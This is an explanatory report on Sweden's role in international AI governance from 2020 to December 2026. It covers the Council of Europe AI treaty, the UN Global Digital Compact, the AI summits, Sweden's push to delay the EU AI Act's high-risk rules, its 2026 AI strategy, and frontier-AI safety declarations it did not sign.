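Sweden has not signed the treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026, and none of the 20 was an EU member state. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, after signing it on 5 September 2024.

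The treaty is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU does not count as a member state. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it would not have taken effect until February 2027.

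Sweden has not signed the Council of Europe treaty because of EU law, not reluctance. According to the proposed ratification decision, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265* (2025), the treaty overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that joining it could affect the EU's common rules. The EU treaties give the Union the sole power to conclude agreements in such cases, so on this reasoning only the Union should become a party.

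Once the treaty is in force, it will bind Sweden because agreements the EU concludes are binding on its member states. The EU will implement it exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, most of which already applies in Sweden. In its declaration on Article 3(1)(b), the EU chose the stronger option and promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, but again through the AI Act. Swedish companies should therefore notice little difference. The promise's practical effect will depend on the AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems the EU has postponed through the Digital Omnibus.

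Sweden could still become a party in its own name. The treaty's members will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which will recommend how to interpret the text and can propose amendments. The EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the Union. France insisted on this in 2024 and Italy in 2025.

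Iceland and Norway are outside the EU and signed for themselves on the opening day. Norway declared at once that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, without tying this to any particular law. By October 2026 neither country had ratified, and Iceland had made no declaration but can still make one when it ratifies. If they ratify, each will have its own seat at the Conference of the Parties, while Sweden will be able to send one representative as part of the EU's delegation. The Nordic and Baltic governments can still coordinate their views, but six of the eight sovereign states among them will have to work through the Commission.

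### Sweden at the United Nations

Sweden has been more visible at the UN, where it can speak for itself. In her October 2024 answer, Malmer Stenergard said that Sweden had led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted that September. Sweden led them jointly with Zambia. In the Compact, governments agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance.

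Leading the talks was a real contribution, but the task was to find wording that nearly 200 governments could accept, so the Compact is not a statement of Swedish policy. Malmer Stenergard also said that Sweden had been responsible since 2011 for drafting a UN resolution on human rights online, and was among the largest donors to civil society groups in this field. A purely innovation-first description of Sweden leaves out this work to protect rights.

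The government devoted one sentence of the 2026 AI Strategy to these commitments, writing that UNESCO's guidelines on AI ethics, the Framework Convention and the Global Digital Compact "guide the development and use of AI". UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its guidelines in 2021. Like the Compact, they are not legally binding. The Framework Convention is a binding treaty, but the EU had not yet ratified it when the strategy came out. The government did not explain how any of the three would affect decisions by Swedish agencies or companies.

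By September 2026 the foreign minister was putting more weight on competitiveness and alliances. Markus Wiechel of the Sweden Democrats had asked for the government's view of a new China-initiated AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. In her reply, *Forum för internationellt samarbete kring artificiell intelligens*, Malmer Stenergard (2026) wrote that a leading role in AI was important for Swedish and European independence and competitiveness. She noted that no EU or NATO country belonged to the Chinese-led organisation and that Sweden had joined Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure technology supply chains. She also called UN work on norms for the safe use of AI important, but did not mention the Framework Convention, which the EU had ratified less than four months earlier.

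## The AI summits and Sweden's case for lighter rules, 2020 to December 2026

Since 2023, governments have also discussed AI at a series of summits. Sweden was absent from the first two but took part in the next two. Over the same period, its ministers argued plainly within the EU for AI rules to be lighter and to come later.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on "frontier" AI, the most advanced models, which they thought could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Sweden was not among the 28. It is also absent from the two texts governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024, a leaders' declaration and a longer ministerial statement.

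No other Nordic or Baltic country appears on these lists either. The hosts invited a limited group, so Sweden was probably absent because it was not invited, not because it refused. The EU took part in both summits and was Sweden's only representation there.

France invited many more countries to the Paris summit in February 2025. Sweden was one of about 60 signatories to the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The statement deals mostly with access to AI, sustainability and work, and much less with dangerous capabilities. It creates no duties, so signing it is weak evidence of Sweden's views on regulation.

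Ebba Busch, then deputy prime minister, represented Sweden at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In her speech, *Tal vid AI Impact Summit*, Busch (2026) thanked India for being the first country from the Global South to host the summit. She used the Hindu myth of the churning of the cosmic ocean, in which gods and demons work together to bring up treasure, to argue for collaboration. Sweden and India reached an agreement on AI at the summit. The agreement fits the government's plan, published the same month, to prioritise AI in its partnerships with other countries.

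Several governments that attended the early summits, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, set up state institutes to test advanced models. Sweden has no known equivalent, and the government's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy* does not propose one. The government has told the Swedish Defence Research Agency to study emerging technologies and has given the privacy authority more money for a regulatory sandbox. But the sandbox is meant to help public bodies use AI, and the government does not mention testing frontier models in either case.

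### The case for lighter and later rules

In October 2020, Sweden and 13 other EU states, including Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, expanded on the 2018 promise to avoid unnecessary regulation in a position paper, *Innovative and trustworthy AI: two sides of the same coin*. The European Commission was then preparing the law that became the AI Act. The 14 governments wanted it to rely on voluntary labels, self-regulation and standards as a supplement to existing law. They accepted that some uses of AI carry high risk, but wanted that category to be the exception and risk assessments to consider both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

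The AI Act places its heaviest duties on a limited set of high-risk uses, but this is poor evidence of the paper's influence because the Commission had already suggested a similar approach in February 2020. Sweden also helped bring about the law. It chaired the Council of the EU when talks with the European Parliament opened in June 2023, and its ambassador joined those of the other 26 member states in endorsing the final text in February 2024.

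In June 2025 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause in parts of the AI Act. He warned that Europe could fall behind in technology, and he found it confusing that the rules would take effect before common standards existed. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover. Without them, it has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy means.

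A delay also means that people whom high-risk systems treat unfairly must wait longer for the Act's safeguards, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. These systems include those that screen job applicants and assess claims for public benefits. Companies that prepared for the original date also lose some of the benefit of preparing.

The Commission rejected a pause in July 2025, but in November it proposed one in the Digital Omnibus, its package of changes to digital laws. The amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

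### How much of this was Sweden's doing

The Swedish government has claimed some of the credit for the Commission's package. In the foreword to the 2026 AI Strategy, Kristersson and Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, wrote that Sweden had pushed for simpler rules and for no new AI legislation until the right standards were in place. They saw their "hard work come to fruition" in the package, according to the Government Offices of Sweden.

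The timing fits this claim, since Kristersson made his request about five months before the Commission changed course. But others made similar requests. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year delay. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The standards were also badly late, which gave the Commission a reason to act regardless of Sweden's request.

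A Swedish proposal whose wording reappears in the Commission's text, or an account from an official who drafted that text, would be stronger evidence, but neither is known. Sweden can fairly say that it asked early and in public, and that the EU later did much of what it had asked for. The claim that its proposals had "an influence" may well be true, but the size of that influence is unknown.

The final law also differs from what Sweden wanted, and on one point it is further from Kristersson's argument than the Commission's first draft was. The draft would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with a latest possible start date. The adopted version has fixed dates, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

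The Swedish government has set up an implementation council to keep Sweden from going beyond the minimum that EU law requires. The council matters less for the AI Act than for many other laws, because the Act applies directly in every member state and national governments mainly decide which authorities enforce it and how they work. An inquiry proposed the necessary changes in a report whose title mentions secure use, effective control and support for innovation, and the government invited comments until 23 February 2026.

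### The international aims of the 2026 strategy

The government presented the strategy on 20 February 2026, the day after Busch spoke in New Delhi. Its main goal is for Sweden to be among the world's top ten AI nations. The government did not say which ranking it would use, so it can easily claim success but will struggle to prove it. Such rankings weigh research, investment, computing power and regulation differently, and a country can be in the top ten on one and well outside it on another.

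The strategy has few international measures for such an ambitious goal. The government wants an active foreign policy on new technology with "likeminded countries", and names its Nordic neighbours as partners in keeping EU rules from holding back innovation. It also wants the Nordic region to become a global leader in AI. The action plan's main Nordic measure is support for New Nordics AI.

The action plan is clearest about how Sweden could gain influence when it discusses technical standards. The government describes them as an alternative or a complement to legislation, and wrote that taking part in international work on them "increases its technological and political influence". This continues the Swedish position of 2018, but with more emphasis on geopolitics. It is a sensible choice for a small country, because experts write standards in committees where a well-prepared delegation can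 count for more than its country's size would suggest, and the AI Act gives those standards legal weight in a market of about 450 million people. The weakness is that companies supply many of the experts, and large companies can afford to send more of them. In the action plan, the government also promised to draw up a separate plan for standards with standards bodies, agencies and "other Swedish interested parties". That plan's stated purpose is to promote Sweden's access to AI and its development of AI, and does not include safety.

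Team Sweden AI is a planned platform for improving Sweden's international position in AI, though its name suggests export promotion more than diplomacy. The government intends to invite "relevant Swedish stakeholders" but did not name any members or give a budget or starting date.

One international measure does have a budget. The government is funding preparations for Polar Connect, a planned fibre-optic cable through the Arctic that would give the Nordic region a faster route to Asia and North America. It set aside SEK 23 million for 2025 and SEK 25 million for 2026, and expects to add SEK 30 million in 2027 and SEK 40 million in 2028. The total of SEK 118 million would pay for studies and planning, not for the cable.

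The Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden’s first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking* adds that Sweden will "push for stable international rules", so the government does not simply want fewer rules. Common rules can help exporters, as the organisers of the 2024 Copenhagen forum argued. But the government did not say what the rules should contain or where it would seek them.

### Rights and existential risk

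Parts of the strategy also fit poorly with the innovation-first description. The government wrote that individual rights and freedoms are "of paramount importance" and that bias and discrimination "must be actively addressed". It wants people to be able to understand, examine and appeal decisions that public bodies make using AI, and users of AI to answer for unintended as well as intended consequences.

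Some measures support these aims, such as inquiries into privacy in data sharing and in welfare technology. But the government has also proposed a law that would let the police and the Security Service use AI for real-time facial recognition in public places. The AI Act bans this except in narrow cases, and only if a member state passes a law allowing it. The government wants to use that exception to fight crime, not to improve competitiveness, so neither "innovation-first" nor "rights-first" describes that choice well.

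The government wrote that worries about misuse, harm to jobs and "future existential risks" need to be "taken seriously". Existential risks threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Few governments mention them in a national AI strategy, and the sentence is a concession to people who fear them.

The next sentences are much weaker. They cover guidance for individuals, information on existing rules and the role of public libraries. Such measures can help a person use a chatbot safely, but they do nothing about a model that its developer cannot control. The passage treats existential risk mainly as something people worry about, and public education as the answer. In the foreword, Kristersson and Slottner connected worry about AI with ignorance of how it works, and added that "applying the brake" has never been a recipe for success.

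The government also says Sweden has world-leading research in "AI security". The Swedish word *säkerhet* means both safety and security, so the phrase may include work on making AI systems behave as intended. The measures in the strategy's section on security and defence concern military technology, crime and disinformation.

### Critics who want more money, and critics who want more safety

AI Sweden (2026) welcomed the strategy's clear goals on the day it came out, but Mikael Ljungblom said they would need courageous leadership and powerful investment. The organisation had been more positive about the 2026 budget, calling the new money a good first step in *Government's AI investments mark a first step* (2025). Its policy manager, Moa Tivell, singled out the "AI workshop", a shared development environment for public agencies. AI Sweden is largely publicly funded and gains from a bigger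 AI budget, but its criticism is still reasonable, because the action plan mostly lists decisions from 2025 and a country that wants to move up a world ranking has to grow faster than its rivals.

TechSverige, the trade association for Swedish technology companies, took a similar view before the strategy appeared. Its *Under construction* (2025) welcomed the first decisions that followed the AI Commission, a government-appointed group whose roadmap contained 75 proposals, but argued that the work could go faster. In parliament, Rashid Farivar of the Sweden Democrats asked which of the 75 the government had carried out, was preparing or considered less urgent. Slottner's reply, in Finansdepartementet's *Uppföljning av regeringens arbete med AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige*, began with domestic measures: research infrastructure, clusters of excellence and graduate schools. The roadmap's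 international proposals have produced fewer visible results, though Team Sweden AI may be one.

Other critics think the government worries too little about safety. The best known is Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who has argued for years that advanced AI could end in catastrophe and that Swedish politicians underrate the danger. The extra money for adoption that AI Sweden wants would bring the top-ten goal closer, but it would do little to address Häggström's concern unless some of it went to research on controlling AI or to a state body able to test frontier models.

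### Two safety declarations without Sweden

In the autumn of 2026 Sweden's neighbours moved towards that second position. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which calls for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The first list of signatories includes the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, among them Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia. Sweden and Lithuania are the only sovereign Nordic or Baltic states not on it.

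The call remained open, so Sweden may have joined later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day after the first list appeared. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had not signed.

A second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), followed on 9 November. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and the developers among them also promised mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. Finland and Norway signed, but Sweden, Denmark, Germany and the Baltic states did not. With so few signatories, Sweden's absence means less than its absence in September.

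Domestic politics could explain both. Sweden held an election on 13 September, and the parties then spent more than two months negotiating over a government. A prime minister who does not know whether he will stay in office has good reason to avoid new international commitments. Sweden is not known to have explained either publicly, so reluctance about the content is also possible.

### The Paris call and a new government

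Sweden did sign a different text from Paris on 2 December, two days after parliament had approved Kristersson for another term. French president Emmanuel Macron and Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten hosted that day's meeting, according to Euronews' *Macron and Jetten to co-host tech creators summit in Paris* (2026). The meeting produced Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), which is about competitiveness and is unrelated to November's safety declaration, also named after Paris.

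Kristersson most likely endorsed the declaration without travelling to Paris, while Rosencrantz represented him at the meeting, which would explain why reports seem to differ on who acted for Sweden. The government announced that Rosencrantz would attend a round table with European leaders and technology companies (Regeringskansliet, *EU-minister Jessica Rosencrantz till Paris för möte om AI och europeisk konkurrenskraft*, 2026). That evening it reported that the participating heads of government had signed the declaration (Regeringskansliet, *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft inom teknik*, 2026). *Kristersson och Ericssons vd skrev under AI-upprop i Paris* (Hannasdotter, 2026) cites the French presidency for Kristersson's signature and the Swedish government for Rosencrantz's presence.

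The heads of eight companies signed as well: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. They presented five industrial projects, one of them on mobile networks that can track objects. The French presidency put the possible gain at up to €150 billion a year once the projects finish between 2030 and 2035. That is less than one percent of the EU's economy, but a very large sum for five projects. As Hannasdotter notes, the presidency has not explained the calculation, and the call gives no funding amounts. The figure is best treated as promotional until someone publishes the method.

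Hannasdotter reports that Sweden will host the next meeting, but no date is known. Hosting would give the government more control over the agenda than it had at any of the four AI summits, and the meeting would be a forum for industrial policy, which suits Sweden's stated priorities. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and the leaders of Germany and the Netherlands signed both this call and the one in September, so supporting European industry evidently did not stop them from asking for mandatory tests of frontier models.

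On 4 December, Kristersson presented his new government, made up of the Moderates, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals. Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, the Centre Party's leader, became deputy prime minister and minister for business, with special responsibility for AI and space. According to *Nya näringsministern* (Cavling, 2026), she called AI this government's most important issue, in the same way as cutting emissions, and said it had to shape all of the government's work. Busch, who had spoken for Sweden in New Delhi, became foreign minister.

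Under the previous government, AI was the responsibility of Slottner, a minister at the finance ministry who mainly handled public administration. Moving it to the business minister suggests a stronger emphasis on growth, but it also restores an older arrangement, since the enterprise ministry wrote the national approach of 2018. Thand Ringqvist has not yet given her view of the September call or of a Swedish safety institute. Any new spending will need support from outside the coalition, which holds 136 of the 349 seats in parliament, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026).
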